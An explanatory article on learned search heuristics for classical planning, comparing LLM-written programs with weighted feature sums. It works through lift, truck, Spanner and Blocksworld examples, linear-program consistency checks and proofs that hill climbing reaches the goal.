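# Learned heuristics as code or as weighted features: how well each can be understood and verified

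## What are learned heuristics, and what does it mean to understand or verify one?

A heuristic is a function that maps a state or an option to a number, which a search or decision procedure uses to decide what to try first. Human experts used to design most specialised heuristics, whereas a learned heuristic comes from an automatic procedure that works from example problems. The procedure can fit the weights in a sum of fixed measurements, or it can produce a program in an ordinary programming language, which today is usually written by a large language model. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, obtained strong heuristics in program form, but they acknowledge that unconstrained Python is harder to interpret and verify than fixed feature sets or linear sums. "Interpret" and "verify" each have several meanings, which are easiest to tell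 apart on a small planning problem.

### A lift and one passenger

Classical planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting situation to a goal, when every action has exactly one outcome. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a lift, four floors and one passenger. The lift starts at floor 1, and the passenger is waiting at floor 2 and has to get to floor 3.

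A state records everything that matters at one moment, here the position of the lift and whether the passenger is waiting, riding or delivered. Actions change the state. The lift can move to any other floor in one action, and the passenger can board or can leave at the destination. Each action has a cost of one. The goal is a condition on states, here that the passenger is delivered. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the lowest-cost plan here has four actions: move to floor 2, board, move to floor 3, leave.

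All this describes a single task. The domain, which planning researchers call Miconic, is the family of all such lift problems, with any number of floors and passengers. Planners usually read the domain and the task from two separate files in a common format, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A learned heuristic of this kind is meant for the whole domain. The learning procedure uses a few small tasks, but the heuristic must then work on much larger ones. In the competition benchmarks that the *LeanPlan* experiments use, the hard test tasks have between 2.5 and 57 times as many objects as the largest training task, depending on the domain.

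Some domains contain dead ends, states from which no plan reaches the goal. Miconic has none, because the lift can always go back. In the Spanner domain, a worker walks down a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts, picking up spanners along the way. Each spanner can tighten only one nut. If the worker walks past a spanner needed for the job, every state from then on is a dead end, even though the worker doesn't run out of spanners until the gate.

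The lift task has twelve states, few enough for a computer to try them all. With twenty floors and twenty passengers there are about 70 billion, so whether a search finishes depends on the order in which it tries them. To expand a state means to generate its successors, the states one action away. Greedy best-first search keeps a list of the states it has generated and always expands the one with the lowest heuristic value. Hill climbing keeps no list and moves from the current state to a successor with a strictly lower value. It fails when there is none, for instance on a plateau, where the best successors only equal the current value. A* search expands the state with the lowest sum of the cost of reaching it and the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, A* returns a lowest-cost plan whenever a plan exists. If the estimate is too high somewhere along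 the best route, A* may reach the goal by a higher-cost route first.

### The same heuristic in two forms

A waiting passenger needs at least two more actions, boarding and leaving. A riding passenger needs at least one. With w for the number of waiting passengers and r for the number of riding ones, this gives a heuristic that Pereira and colleagues use as an illustration in *LeanPlan*:

h(s) = 2 · w(s) + 1 · r(s)

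The counts w and r are features, fixed and defined measurements of a state, and the numbers 2 and 1 are their weights. Pommerening, Helmert and Bonet (2019), in *Higher-Dimensional Potential Heuristics for Optimal Classical Planning*, use the established name for weighted sums of simple state features, potential heuristics. Francès, Corrêa and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Potential Heuristics for Classical Planning*, call such a sum generalised when the same features and weights apply to every task of a domain, as they do here. The same heuristic in Python looks like this:

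```python
def h(state):
    total = 0
    for passenger in state.passengers:
        if passenger.waiting:
            total += 2
        elif passenger.riding:
            total += 1
    return total
```

Both versions return 2 at the start of the lift task, 1 once the passenger is aboard and 0 at the end. A learning procedure can change only the weights and the list of features in the first form, whereas it could write a Python function containing nested loops, forty special cases or a small search of its own. Neural networks that output the number directly are a third form.

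### Properties that one may want to verify

Let h\*(s) be the minimum cost of a plan from state s, or infinity if s is a dead end, and let c(a) be the cost of action a. A state is alive if the search can reach it from the start, it is not a goal state, and a plan from it exists.

| Property | Definition | Does 2w + r have it in Miconic? |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | h returns a value on every input | Yes, the loop runs once per passenger |
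| Goal awareness | h(s) = 0 in every goal state | Yes |
| Consistency | h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) whenever action a leads from s to s′ | Yes |
| Admissibility | h(s) ≤ h\*(s) in every state | Yes |
| Descending | every alive state has a successor with a lower value | No |
| Dead-end avoiding | no lower-valued successor of an alive state is a dead end | Yes, because there are no dead ends |

A heuristic written as a program might never return, and a search that calls it would then hang. This is rarely a concern with weighted sums, since adding finitely many counts always ends.

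Admissibility is the property that A* needs, and it is awkward to check directly because h\*(s) depends on every possible plan from s. Goal awareness and consistency concern one state or one action at a time, and together they imply it. Take any plan from s₀ with actions a₁ to aₙ that passes through s₁, s₂ and so on and ends in a goal state sₙ. Applying consistency once per action gives

h(s₀) ≤ c(a₁) + h(s₁) ≤ c(a₁) + c(a₂) + h(s₂) ≤ … ≤ c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ) + h(sₙ).

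Because h is goal-aware, the last term is zero, so h(s₀) is at most the cost of the plan. This holds for every plan, including the cheapest, so h(s₀) ≤ h\*(s₀). If s₀ has no plan, h\*(s₀) = ∞ and the inequality still holds.

The check for 2w + r has three cases. Moving the lift changes neither count. Boarding turns a waiting passenger into a riding one and lowers the value by one. Leaving also lowers it by one. No action lowers the value by more than its cost, and the value is zero when everybody has arrived, so the heuristic is admissible in every lift task, however large. The argument depends on the assumption that nobody waits at two floors at once. PDDL does not enforce such assumptions, so a careful proof has to include them.

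A small change to a weight shows why tests are a poor substitute for proof. The heuristic 3w + r never overestimates on tasks with a single passenger, because a waiting passenger needs at least three actions to board, travel and leave. But if two passengers are waiting at the lift's floor and share a destination, it returns 6, although five actions are enough: two boardings, one shared ride and two exits. Tests with only one passenger per task would never reveal this error. Single-passenger tasks also show that an admissible heuristic can be inconsistent, since boarding takes one action but lowers the value by two, from 3 to 1.

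Greedy methods need a property other than admissibility. The full Miconic heuristic in *LeanPlan* is 2w + r plus the number of distinct floors the lift still has to visit, excluding its current floor. At the start of the one-passenger task its value is 4, which is exactly right, and Pereira and colleagues prove that it is goal-aware and consistent, and therefore admissible. Hill climbing can still get stuck with it. Moving the lift to floor 2 lowers the value to 3, but so does moving it empty to floor 3, the destination. From floor 3, every move leaves the value at 3 or raises it.

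A heuristic that is both descending and dead-end avoiding rules this out. Each step of hill climbing then lowers the value, so the search never revisits a state and must stop if the number of states is finite. It can only stop at a goal, because every other state on its path is alive and has a lower successor. If the values are whole numbers, the number of steps is at most the difference between the starting and lowest values, a result that Francès and colleagues build on. Both properties are needed. In Spanner, for example, the number of loose nuts plus the distance to the gate falls with every step towards the gate, even the step that leaves a needed spanner behind.

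The full condition covers states that a greedy search would never visit. In their work on Python heuristics, Pereira and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker version that they call direct. It applies only to alive states that the search can reach from the start through strictly decreasing values. Each of these states must have a lower-valued successor, and no such successor may be a dead end. This is still enough for hill climbing. None of these greedy conditions implies admissibility. For example, ten times the true remaining cost is descending and dead-end avoiding, but it overestimates in every state except the goal and the dead ends.

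### Online bin packing

Some of the best-studied learned programs solve online bin packing, in which items of various sizes arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next item is known. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A priority function scores each bin with enough room, using the item's size and the space left, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) compares learned priority functions with three classical rules. Among the bins with enough room, FirstFit picks the one with the lowest index, BestFit the fullest, and WorstFit the emptiest already in use. Suppose three open bins have 45, 30 and 60 units free, in that order, and an item of size 28 arrives. FirstFit puts it in the first, BestFit in the second and WorstFit in the third. Each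 rule amounts to a weighted sum with a single feature. BestFit scores a bin by minus its free space, WorstFit by its free space, and FirstFit by minus its index.

### Readable, interpretable and verifiable

A heuristic is readable if a person can follow what each line or term computes. Code in a familiar language is often readable. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025) call their search components transparent because a general-purpose language, in their case Rust, allows people to inspect, debug and test them. This is a fair claim about readability.

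Interpretability is more demanding. A heuristic is interpretable if a person can correctly predict, from the heuristic itself, how it behaves and why it does well or badly. This definition builds on a test that Herrmann and Pallez take from *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016), under which a method is interpretable if "a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". For heuristics, they set a harder test, which is whether someone who looked at the program could have predicted that it would beat BestFit. Researchers can also test prediction with a survey. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) asked participants multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and measured interpretability by the share they answered correctly. Such surveys have no agreed protocol,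 so their results are hard to compare.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three properties that people often confuse when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure, for example whether it provably converges to a unique solution. The lift heuristic is simulatable and decomposable both as a formula and as code. Neither form shows how the heuristic was found, so algorithmic transparency has to be judged separately, and a language model that writes code offers very little of it.

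Lipton wrote about models that classify or predict, but two of his warnings also apply here. First, linear models are not inherently interpretable. A person cannot simulate a sum with thousands of terms, and weights can mislead even in short sums. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. Second, simulatability may depend on the size of the model or on the length of the computation, which can differ greatly in programs. A ten-line function with nested loops may take a million steps. A very long function may run only three of its lines on a given state.

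The three terms are still used, but not always in the same sense. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts a model as algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Any heuristic with published source code would meet that definition, so Lipton's is more useful for comparing code with weighted sums.

A heuristic is verifiable with respect to a property if someone can show that the property holds on all inputs in scope, not only on tested ones. A claim that a heuristic is verified has to name both the property and the scope. For example, 2w + r is provably admissible but also provably not descending, so calling it "verified" without naming the property means little.

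A heuristic can be readable without being interpretable. FunSearch, a language-model system, produced a bin packing program called c14 that is a few lines of ordinary arithmetic. One line subtracts the score of the neighboring bin from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez could follow every operation but still needed several rounds of experiments to find out what the program does. They found that it roughly opens a new bin when WorstFit would leave less than about 20 units free, a threshold that doesn't appear in the code.

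The converse, predicting a heuristic's values without following its code, is less common because prediction usually starts from reading the code. It occurs when a heuristic calls a heavily optimised routine for computing shortest distances. Few people could follow the routine line by line, but anyone who knows what it is supposed to compute can predict the values if the routine is correct.

Learned heuristics are often interpretable but unverified. For Blocksworld, a domain about restacking blocks, Pereira and colleagues explain in plain words that their final program works because it counts two actions per misplaced block and adds two more when blocks stand in each other's way in a cycle. They checked the direct property only on small training tasks, under a time limit. The program worked on all the test tasks, but nobody has proved that it always will.

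It is just as easy to construct a heuristic that can be verified but not understood. Such a heuristic can run any program that always terminates, however obscure, and return the smaller of the program's output and 2w + r. The result is admissible in every lift task because it never exceeds 2w + r, which is itself never too high. The proof does not require knowing what the program computes.

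## Why can a linear program check a weighted sum of features?

The proof that 2w + r is admissible only required checking how far each kind of action could lower the value. *From Non-Negative to General Operator Cost Partitioning* (Pommerening, Helmert and colleagues, 2015) turned this style of argument into a calculation for any classical planning task and introduced potential heuristics.

Each variable has a finite list of possible values, and a state assigns it exactly one of them. A fact is a variable together with one of its values, such as "the truck is at A". Every fact has a weight, and the value of a state is the sum of the weights of its facts. *Planning and Optimization F12. Potential Heuristics* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) compares this to how chess players count material, with 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

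### One inequality per action

Rearranged, the consistency condition is h(s) − h(s′) ≤ c(a). If h is a sum over facts, every fact that the action leaves alone appears in both h(s) and h(s′) and cancels out. What remains is

(weights of the facts that a removes) − (weights of the facts that a adds) ≤ c(a).

The condition no longer depends on the state, so a single inequality covers every state in which the action is possible. If the weights violate that inequality, every such state is a counterexample to consistency. The heuristic is therefore consistent exactly when the weights satisfy the inequalities for all actions.

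Goal awareness needs one more inequality, that the weights of the goal facts sum to at most 0. The earlier definition required exactly 0, but weights can be negative, and the proof of admissibility still works if the last term in its chain is below zero. Some admissible sums fail these tests, such as 3w + r in lift tasks with a single passenger.

The derivation requires tasks to be in a normal form. Each action's precondition must specify the old value of every variable the action changes, because otherwise the weight it removes from the sum would depend on the state. The goal must specify a value for every variable, so that there is only one goal state to check. These rules don't exclude any tasks, because any task can be efficiently converted into an equivalent one that follows them.

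If the weights are known, checking them takes only a few additions and subtractions per action. If they are unknown, the same inequalities become the constraints of a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. Solvers can do this in polynomial time, and any weights they return define a heuristic that is goal-aware and consistent, and therefore admissible.

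### A truck and a package

Suppose a truck is at A or B, and a package is at A, at B or in the truck. Both must end at B, and every action costs 1. Let t(A) and t(B) be the weights for the truck's position, and p(A), p(in) and p(B) those for the package. The six actions and one goal give seven constraints. Loading and unloading require the truck to be in the right place but don't move it, so the truck's weight cancels in those constraints.

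| Goal or action | Constraint | Left side for the weights below |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | t(B) + p(B) ≤ 0 | 0 |
| Drive from A to B | t(A) − t(B) ≤ 1 | 1 |
| Drive from B to A | t(B) − t(A) ≤ 1 | −1 |
| Load at A | p(A) − p(in) ≤ 1 | 1 |
| Unload at A | p(in) − p(A) ≤ 1 | −1 |
| Load at B | p(B) − p(in) ≤ 1 | −1 |
| Unload at B | p(in) − p(B) ≤ 1 | 1 |

Suppose the truck and the package both start at A, and we want to maximize the value of that state, t(A) + p(A). The constraints give t(A) ≤ t(B) + 1 and p(A) ≤ p(in) + 1 ≤ p(B) + 2, so t(A) + p(A) ≤ t(B) + p(B) + 3 ≤ 3. The weights t(A) = 1, t(B) = 0, p(A) = 2, p(in) = 1 and p(B) = 0 reach this limit and satisfy all seven constraints. The true cost is also 3, because the package must be loaded, driven to B and unloaded.

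The number of constraints grows much more slowly than the number of states. With twenty packages, the task has about 7 billion states but only 83 constraints: two for driving, four per package and one for the goal. The resulting weights are specific to that task. A single proof covering every task in a domain requires different features and a different argument.

### Choosing among the admissible solutions

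Many sets of weights satisfy the constraints, so the linear program needs an objective to choose among them. In the truck task, one could maximise the value of the state with the truck at B and the package at A. The maximum is 2, but t(A) doesn't appear in the objective and can be anything from −1 to 1 if t(B) is 0. If the solver returns −1 for t(A), the start state has a value of 1 instead of 3, and the heuristic is still admissible but less useful.

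This choice also gives a value of −1 to the state with the truck at A and the package delivered. Since no plan has a negative cost, search algorithms replace negative values with zero. *Potential Heuristics* (Lauer and Fišer, 2025) rewrites the constraints so that the heuristic must be consistent only after this replacement. This allows more informative heuristics, but finding them requires solving mixed-integer programs, which takes more time and memory than solving linear programs.

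Different heuristics can be optimal for the same objective. In their 2015 experiments, Pommerening and colleagues maximised the heuristic value of the start state in two mathematically equivalent ways. The two resulting heuristics always agreed on the start state but could differ widely elsewhere, and they solved 638 and 610 tasks. A heuristic that took the higher of the two values in each state solved 657.

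*New Optimization Functions for Potential Heuristics* (Seipp, Pommerening and Helmert, 2015) compares objectives on 1,396 competition tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Maximising the start state's value solved 611 tasks. Maximising the average over all combinations of values solved 659, even though many of them can never occur. Maximising the average over 1,000 states sampled by random walks from the start solved 679.

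Their best method solved 693 tasks by computing up to 100 heuristics that suit different sampled states and using the highest value. The maximum of several admissible heuristics is admissible, so the guarantee still holds, but a reader may have 100 tables of weights to read. Solving a new linear program in every state gives the highest value that any consistent sum over single facts can have there, but this is slow, so it solved only 632 tasks.

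Dead ends complicate the choice of objective because their true distance to the goal is infinite. The constraints may therefore let their values grow without limit, and an average that includes them may have no maximum. To prevent this, Seipp and colleagues capped every weight at 100 million, so a weight near the cap gives no information about distance to the goal.

### Adding pairs of facts

The weights 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 give the true cost in five of the six truck states. In the sixth, with the truck at B and the package at A, they give 2, but the true cost is 4 because the truck has to drive to A and back. No weights for single facts can give this state a value above 2, because the constraints imply t(B) + p(A) ≤ t(B) + p(B) + 2 ≤ 2.

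Adding a feature for the pair "truck at B and package at A" with weight 2 makes the heuristic equal the true cost in all six states and keeps it consistent. Only driving can change this feature. Driving from B to A with the package at A removes t(B) and the pair and adds t(A), so the value falls by 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, which is the cost of the action. Driving the other way with the package at A raises the value by 1. If the package is elsewhere, driving does not change the feature. A pair weight above 2 would violate the constraint for driving from B to A.

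This check had to consider where the package was, although driving doesn't affect the package. With more packages, a naive check would go through every combination of their positions. Pommerening and colleagues show in their work on higher-dimensional potential heuristics that this is unnecessary for pairs. If an action changes the truth of a pair, at most one variable of that pair lies outside the action. The check can therefore choose the worst value of each outside variable separately and add up the worst cases. An extra unknown for each action and outside variable represents the worst case, and the constraints stay linear. The number of constraints grows at most in proportion to actions times variables times values per variable.

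Pairs of facts also helped on the competition benchmarks. Among 696 tasks for which the researchers knew the true cost and could compute the heuristic within 24 hours, the best heuristic with pairs matched the true cost at the start in 63 percent, compared with 16 percent using single facts alone.

### Three or more facts

When a feature contains three facts, an action can involve one of their variables but not the other two. The worst value of one of those two may then depend on the value of the other, so their values can no longer be chosen separately.

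Pommerening and colleagues prove that this difficulty is fundamental by turning graph colouring into a consistency check. The colouring problem is to decide whether each node of a network can have one of three colours so that connected nodes always differ. In their planning task, zero-cost actions can recolour any node while a switch is off, and another zero-cost action turns the switch on. The heuristic is 0 while the switch is off. Once it is on, the heuristic is the number of connections whose ends share a colour, minus 1. This is −1 for a correct colouring and at least 0 for any other. Because turning on the switch has zero cost, the heuristic is inconsistent exactly when a correct colouring exists.

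Each feature in this construction combines at most three facts (the switch and the colours of two nodes). Checking consistency is therefore coNP-complete in general. A single state and action are enough to demonstrate a violation, but every known method for ruling out all violations takes exponential time in the worst case. The check always finishes in principle because a task has finitely many states, whereas such questions can be undecidable for arbitrary programs.

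Larger features are still manageable if they overlap in a simple way. The overlap can be described by a graph of the variables for each action, in which two variables outside the action are connected if some feature contains both of them and a variable of the action. The graph's treewidth measures how complex these connections are. It is 0 without connections, 1 for a tree and n − 1 if all n variables are connected to each other. If each of the n variables has at most d values and the treewidth is k, the number of constraints per action grows at most in proportion to n · dᵏ⁺¹.

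Suppose that features combine the truck with two packages. If they cover only neighbouring packages in a list, the graph for driving is a chain with treewidth 1, and the check stays small. If they cover every pair of packages, the treewidth grows with the number of packages and the check grows exponentially. Features that combine only two facts create no connections in the graph, so they are always easy to check.

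Whether a linear program can do the check also depends on the property. Consistency is a list of conditions that must all hold. The descending property requires at least one good action in each state, and linear constraints cannot directly express that choice. Dold and Helmert (2026), in *Compact Representatives of Potential Heuristics*, studied a related condition, that every non-goal state has a successor with a lower value. Deciding whether a task has a potential heuristic that meets this condition with features of a given size is complete for a complexity class that contains both NP and coNP and is probably larger than either.

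### How many features does a perfect heuristic need?

The truck needed one pair of facts to make its heuristic exact everywhere. In *An Empirical Study of Perfect Potential Heuristics*, Corrêa and Pommerening (2019) looked for exact heuristics in competition tasks small enough to compute the true cost of every state. They started with single facts, then added pairs, triples and so on until a linear program found weights that reproduced every finite cost. The method finished on 79 tasks from 16 domains.

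Pairs were enough for all the tasks the method finished in only one of these domains. In each of the others, at least one task needed features of four to eight facts. Of the 79 tasks, 56 used fewer than 100 features, but one used 9,802. These counts are upper bounds on the number needed, because the method minimised the size of the features and not their number.

The simplest task in Gripper, a domain in which a robot carries balls between rooms, used 1,856 features of up to seven facts. Much of this complexity came from impossible states, such as those with an object in two places at once. Requiring exact values only in states reachable from the start reduced the total to 192 features of up to five facts. In a Rovers task, the number fell from 900 to 26. A practical method cannot easily exploit this, because the reachable states generally have no short description.

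Near-perfect heuristics may be much simpler than perfect ones. Corrêa and Pommerening also added features one at a time, choosing the feature and weight that most reduced the total error. A few large features often reduced the error most, and many later ones made only small corrections.

### Reading the weights

In the truck example, each weight for a single fact counts the actions that one object needs on its own. The truck at A needs one drive, and the package at A needs loading and unloading. The pair weight of 2 counts the two extra drives the truck needs to fetch the package. The weights also show which actions make progress. In the heuristic without the pair, unloading at B always lowers the value by 1. *Operator-Potential Heuristics for Symbolic Search* (Fišer, Torralba and Hoffmann, 2022) builds on these per-action changes to guide searches that handle whole sets of states at once.

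But a weight has no fixed meaning by itself. Adding 5 to both truck weights and subtracting 5 from all three package weights leaves every state's value unchanged. In the pair heuristic, raising the weight of the package at A from 2 to 4 and replacing the pair with "truck at A and package at A" at weight −2 also leaves the values of all six states unchanged. However, the pair now represents a saving when the truck is already at A.

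*Potential Heuristics as Real-Valued Multilinear Polynomials* (2026) shows how to give each heuristic exactly one set of weights when every variable is either true or false. Features can require variables to be true but not false, and a constant term is allowed. People can then compare heuristics term by term. Converting a heuristic to this form never makes its largest feature larger, but in the extreme case it turns a single feature over n variables into 2ⁿ features.

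Large weights can also be misleading. Dold and Helmert give an example in which replacing a weight of 10,000,000,000,000,003 with 3 does not change the order of the states. The two heuristics are equivalent for a greedy search that only compares values, but not for A*, which adds the value to the cost so far.

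## How can a weighted sum of features be proved to work on every task of a domain?

A heuristic for a whole domain needs features that exist in every task, such as the number of packages that have not arrived, rather than features of a particular truck or package. *Generalized Potential Heuristics for Classical Planning* builds such features from the vocabulary of the domain file. The resulting heuristic is meant to be descending and dead-end avoiding in every task, so that hill climbing always reaches the goal if the task is solvable.

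### Features that exist in every task

Each feature is either the size of a set of objects or the distance between two such sets. The sets come from description logic, a family of restricted logical languages for describing groups of objects. Properties in the domain file, such as "tightened", are sets of objects, and relations, such as "on", are sets of pairs. A few operators combine them into new sets.

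Abdulaziz, Pommerening and Corrêa (2022), in *Mechanically Proving Guarantees of Generalized Heuristics*, give a small example from Blocksworld, where the goal is to clear certain blocks:

h(s) = 2 · |∃on⁺.clear_G| + |holding|

Here clear_G is the set of blocks that must be clear in the goal, and on⁺ means "on, directly or with other blocks in between". The expression ∃on⁺.clear_G describes every block above a block that must be clear. Lifting the top block off such a pile changes the value by −2 + 1 = −1, and putting it on the table changes it by another −1. The formula doesn't refer to any particular block, so the same argument holds for any number of blocks.

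The Spanner heuristic uses four more symbols. ⊤ is the set of all objects, ¬C is the set of objects not in C, C ⊓ D is the set of objects in both C and D, and R⁻¹ is the relation R with the order of each pair reversed.

### The Spanner heuristic, term by term

For Spanner, the domain with the one-way path and the single-use spanners, Francès and colleagues designed this heuristic by hand:

h(s) = |S₁| + |S₂| + dist(S₃, link, S₄) + 2 · |S₅|

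| Set | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | spanner ⊓ ∃at.⊤ | spanners that nobody has picked up |
| S₂ | nut ⊓ ¬tightened | loose nuts |
| S₃ | ∃at⁻¹.man | the worker's location |
| S₄ | ∃at⁻¹.S₂ | locations with a loose nut |
| S₅ | spanner ⊓ ∃at.∃link⁺.S₃ | spanners lying behind the worker |

The distance is the number of links from the worker to the nearest loose nut, or zero if no nut is loose. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the domain with a task small enough to follow by hand. The path leads from a shed through locations 1 and 2 to the gate. There is one spanner at each numbered location, and there are two loose nuts at the gate.

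| Action | Spanners not picked up | Loose nuts | Distance | Spanners behind | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start in the shed) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Walk to location 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Pick up the spanner | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Walk to location 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Pick up the spanner | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Walk to the gate | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tighten a nut | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
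| Tighten the other nut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each action lowers the value by exactly one. But if the worker leaves location 1 without its spanner, the distance falls by one and leaving the spanner behind adds two. The value rises from 6 to 7, so hill climbing never takes this step.

The general proof in the accompanying technical report follows the same pattern. If a spanner is at the worker's location, picking it up lowers the value by one. If there is none and the worker is not yet at the gate, walking on lowers the value by one. At the gate, tightening a loose nut lowers the value by one. The worker must have a usable spanner there, because otherwise the state would be a dead end. If no nut is loose, the state is a goal. These cases cover every alive state, so the heuristic is descending.

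The heuristic avoids dead ends because the only step that can lead from an alive state to a dead end is walking away from a spanner, and that step raises the value by at least −1 + 2 = 1. A weight of 1 instead of 2 would also be enough, since the value would then stay the same and hill climbing would still not take the step.

The proof does not distinguish needed spanners from spare ones. With ten spanners and two nuts, hill climbing collects all ten. The heuristic also overestimates the true cost in such tasks, so it is not admissible.

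### Why the number of steps is linear

In a task with n objects, a set has at most n members and a shortest path has at most n links, so every feature lies between 0 and n. The Spanner weights are 1, 1, 1 and 2 in every task, so the heuristic's value lies between 0 and 5n. Hill climbing lowers this value by at least one per step and therefore stops after at most 5n steps. The example has nine objects, which gives a limit of 45 steps. Its starting value is 7, which lowers the limit to 7 steps.

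The same reasoning applies to any descending, dead-end avoiding heuristic of this form, with the sum of the absolute weights in place of 5. If weights can be fractions, the value might fall by ever smaller amounts. Francès and colleagues therefore require a successor whose value is at least 1 lower, and have hill climbing always choose the successor with the lowest value. Each step takes polynomial time, so the whole search does too. However, the method cannot cover domains where plan length must grow faster than the number of objects.

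The weights must not depend on the task, and this is where the richer features help. For Blocksworld, earlier potential heuristics over facts needed exponentially large weights that differed from task to task. With description logic, four features are enough:

h(s) = −4 · (well-placed blocks) − (held blocks) − 2 · (blocks on the table) − 2 · (held blocks whose target is ready)

A block is well-placed if it and everything below it are where the goal requires. If a misplaced block is on top of a pile and the block's target is not ready yet, lifting the block changes the value by −1, and putting it on the table changes the value by +1 − 2. Once the target is ready, picking the block up again changes the value by +2 − 1 − 2, and stacking it changes the value by −4 + 1 + 2. Each of the four actions lowers the value by one.

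### Learning the features and weights

People designed the heuristics above, but Francès and colleagues also learn such heuristics from small tasks. Their program first generates every feature up to a complexity limit. The complexity of a set is the number of symbols in its formula, not counting ⊤, so "nut ⊓ ¬tightened" has complexity 4. The program then generates all reachable states of a few training tasks, each with at most 15,000 states, and labels the dead ends.

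In each of these states, the value of every feature is a known number and only the weights are unknown. The learner looks for weights that meet two conditions:

- every alive state s has a successor s′ with h(s′) + 1 ≤ h(s);
- h(s′) ≥ h(s) whenever an action leads from an alive state s to a dead end s′.

The condition on dead ends is an ordinary linear constraint, but the other condition involves a choice between successors, which is not linear. The learner therefore solves a mixed integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each action out of an alive state gets an unknown that is 0 or 1. An action whose unknown is 1 must lower the value by at least one, and every alive state must have at least one such action. Among all solutions, the learner selects the one whose features have the lowest total complexity, on the grounds that simple features are more likely to work in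 other tasks.

To save time, the learner starts with 100 random states, their successors and the states along one lowest-cost plan. It solves the program for these states, checks the resulting heuristic on all the training states, adds some of the states where the heuristic fails and tries again. In the experiments it never needed more than three rounds. If the program has no solution, no heuristic built from the features in the pool has the required property, and the learner can raise the complexity limit.

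The experiments covered four domains. The Gripper tasks have a single target room for all the balls and allow any number of robots, grippers and rooms. In VisitAll, a robot has to visit every place on a map. The complexity limit was 8 for counts and 5 for distances.

| | Gripper | Miconic | Spanner | VisitAll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 8 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Features in the pool | 469 | 2,105 | 904 | 330 |
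| Features in the heuristic | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Total complexity | 18 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| Total time | 8 hours | 32 minutes | 178 seconds | 87 seconds |

The method did not scale to Blocksworld or Logistics, a domain about delivering packages by truck and plane. In Blocksworld, the set of well-placed blocks alone has complexity 43, and a complexity limit high enough for the hand-designed heuristic would allow about two million features.

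### A learned heuristic for the lift

The heuristic that the program learned for Miconic is short enough to test by hand:

h(s) = −3 · (passengers aboard) − 5 · (passengers served) + 2 · [everyone who starts at the lift's floor is aboard] + [everyone who wants to go to the lift's floor has been served]

Each square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the task with one passenger, who wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3, the start has value 3. The value falls to 1 after moving to floor 2, to 0 after the passenger boards, to −1 after moving to floor 3 and to −2 after the passenger leaves. An empty trip to floor 3 at the start lowers the value to 2, but moving from there to floor 2 still lowers it to 1. After such a trip, the consistent heuristic from *LeanPlan* can leave hill climbing stuck.

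All four terms are easy to read, but few readers would predict the behaviour they lead to. Suppose one passenger has arrived, the lift is back at the floor where that passenger started, and a second passenger is waiting at another floor to go to a third one. The first passenger is no longer aboard, so the bracket with weight 2 is 0. It is also 0 at the second passenger's floor, and fetching that passenger leaves the value unchanged. The value falls only if the first passenger boards again, which changes it by −3 + 2 = −1.

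Abdulaziz and colleagues mention a modelling bug in the usual Miconic encoding that lets passengers board at their original floor even when they are already aboard. Nothing in their description of the action stops passengers who have already arrived from boarding there again. The learned heuristic is descending only because the encoding allows this pointless boarding. If the encoding excluded it, hill climbing could get stuck.

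### From training states to every task

A solution to the mixed integer program guarantees the two conditions only on the training states. If hill climbing gets stuck in a new task, the learner can add a constraint and solve the program again. Assuming the new task has a plan, either some earlier step led into a dead end and should not have lowered the value, or the last state should have had a successor with a lower value. The learner cannot determine which, so the constraint allows either repair. Repeating this process fixes failures one at a time but does not prove that none remain.

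Francès and colleagues report that the learned heuristics can be proved by hand to work on every task of their domains, except in VisitAll, where this holds only up to a maximum distance between places that depends on the training tasks. The technical report gives proofs only for the hand-designed heuristics.

Hand proofs can themselves contain mistakes, and the one for Gripper does. The hand-designed Gripper heuristic is

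h(s) = 8 · (balls lying in wrong rooms) + 4 · (carried balls) − 2 · (balls carried in the target room) − (robots in wrong rooms that contain balls)

According to the technical report, picking up the last ball in a wrong room changes the value by −8 + 4 + 1 = −3. The final +1 is for the robot that picks up the ball, because it is no longer in a room with balls. But every other robot in that room also adds 1. If four robots with empty grippers share a room with the only undelivered ball, picking it up changes the value by −8 + 4 + 4 = 0. Sending a robot away raises the value by 1, so no successor of this state has a lower value. The heuristic is therefore not descending for an arbitrary number of robots, which the proof is meant to cover.

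The published formula for spanners behind the worker also contains a mistake. It inverts the link relation, so under the paper's definitions it selects the spanners that are still ahead. As written, the heuristic would have a value of 8 at location 1 in the example, 7 if the worker picks up the spanner and 5 if the worker walks past it instead, so hill climbing would lead to a dead end. The proof is unaffected because it uses the meaning given in words, but a planner has to evaluate the formula itself.

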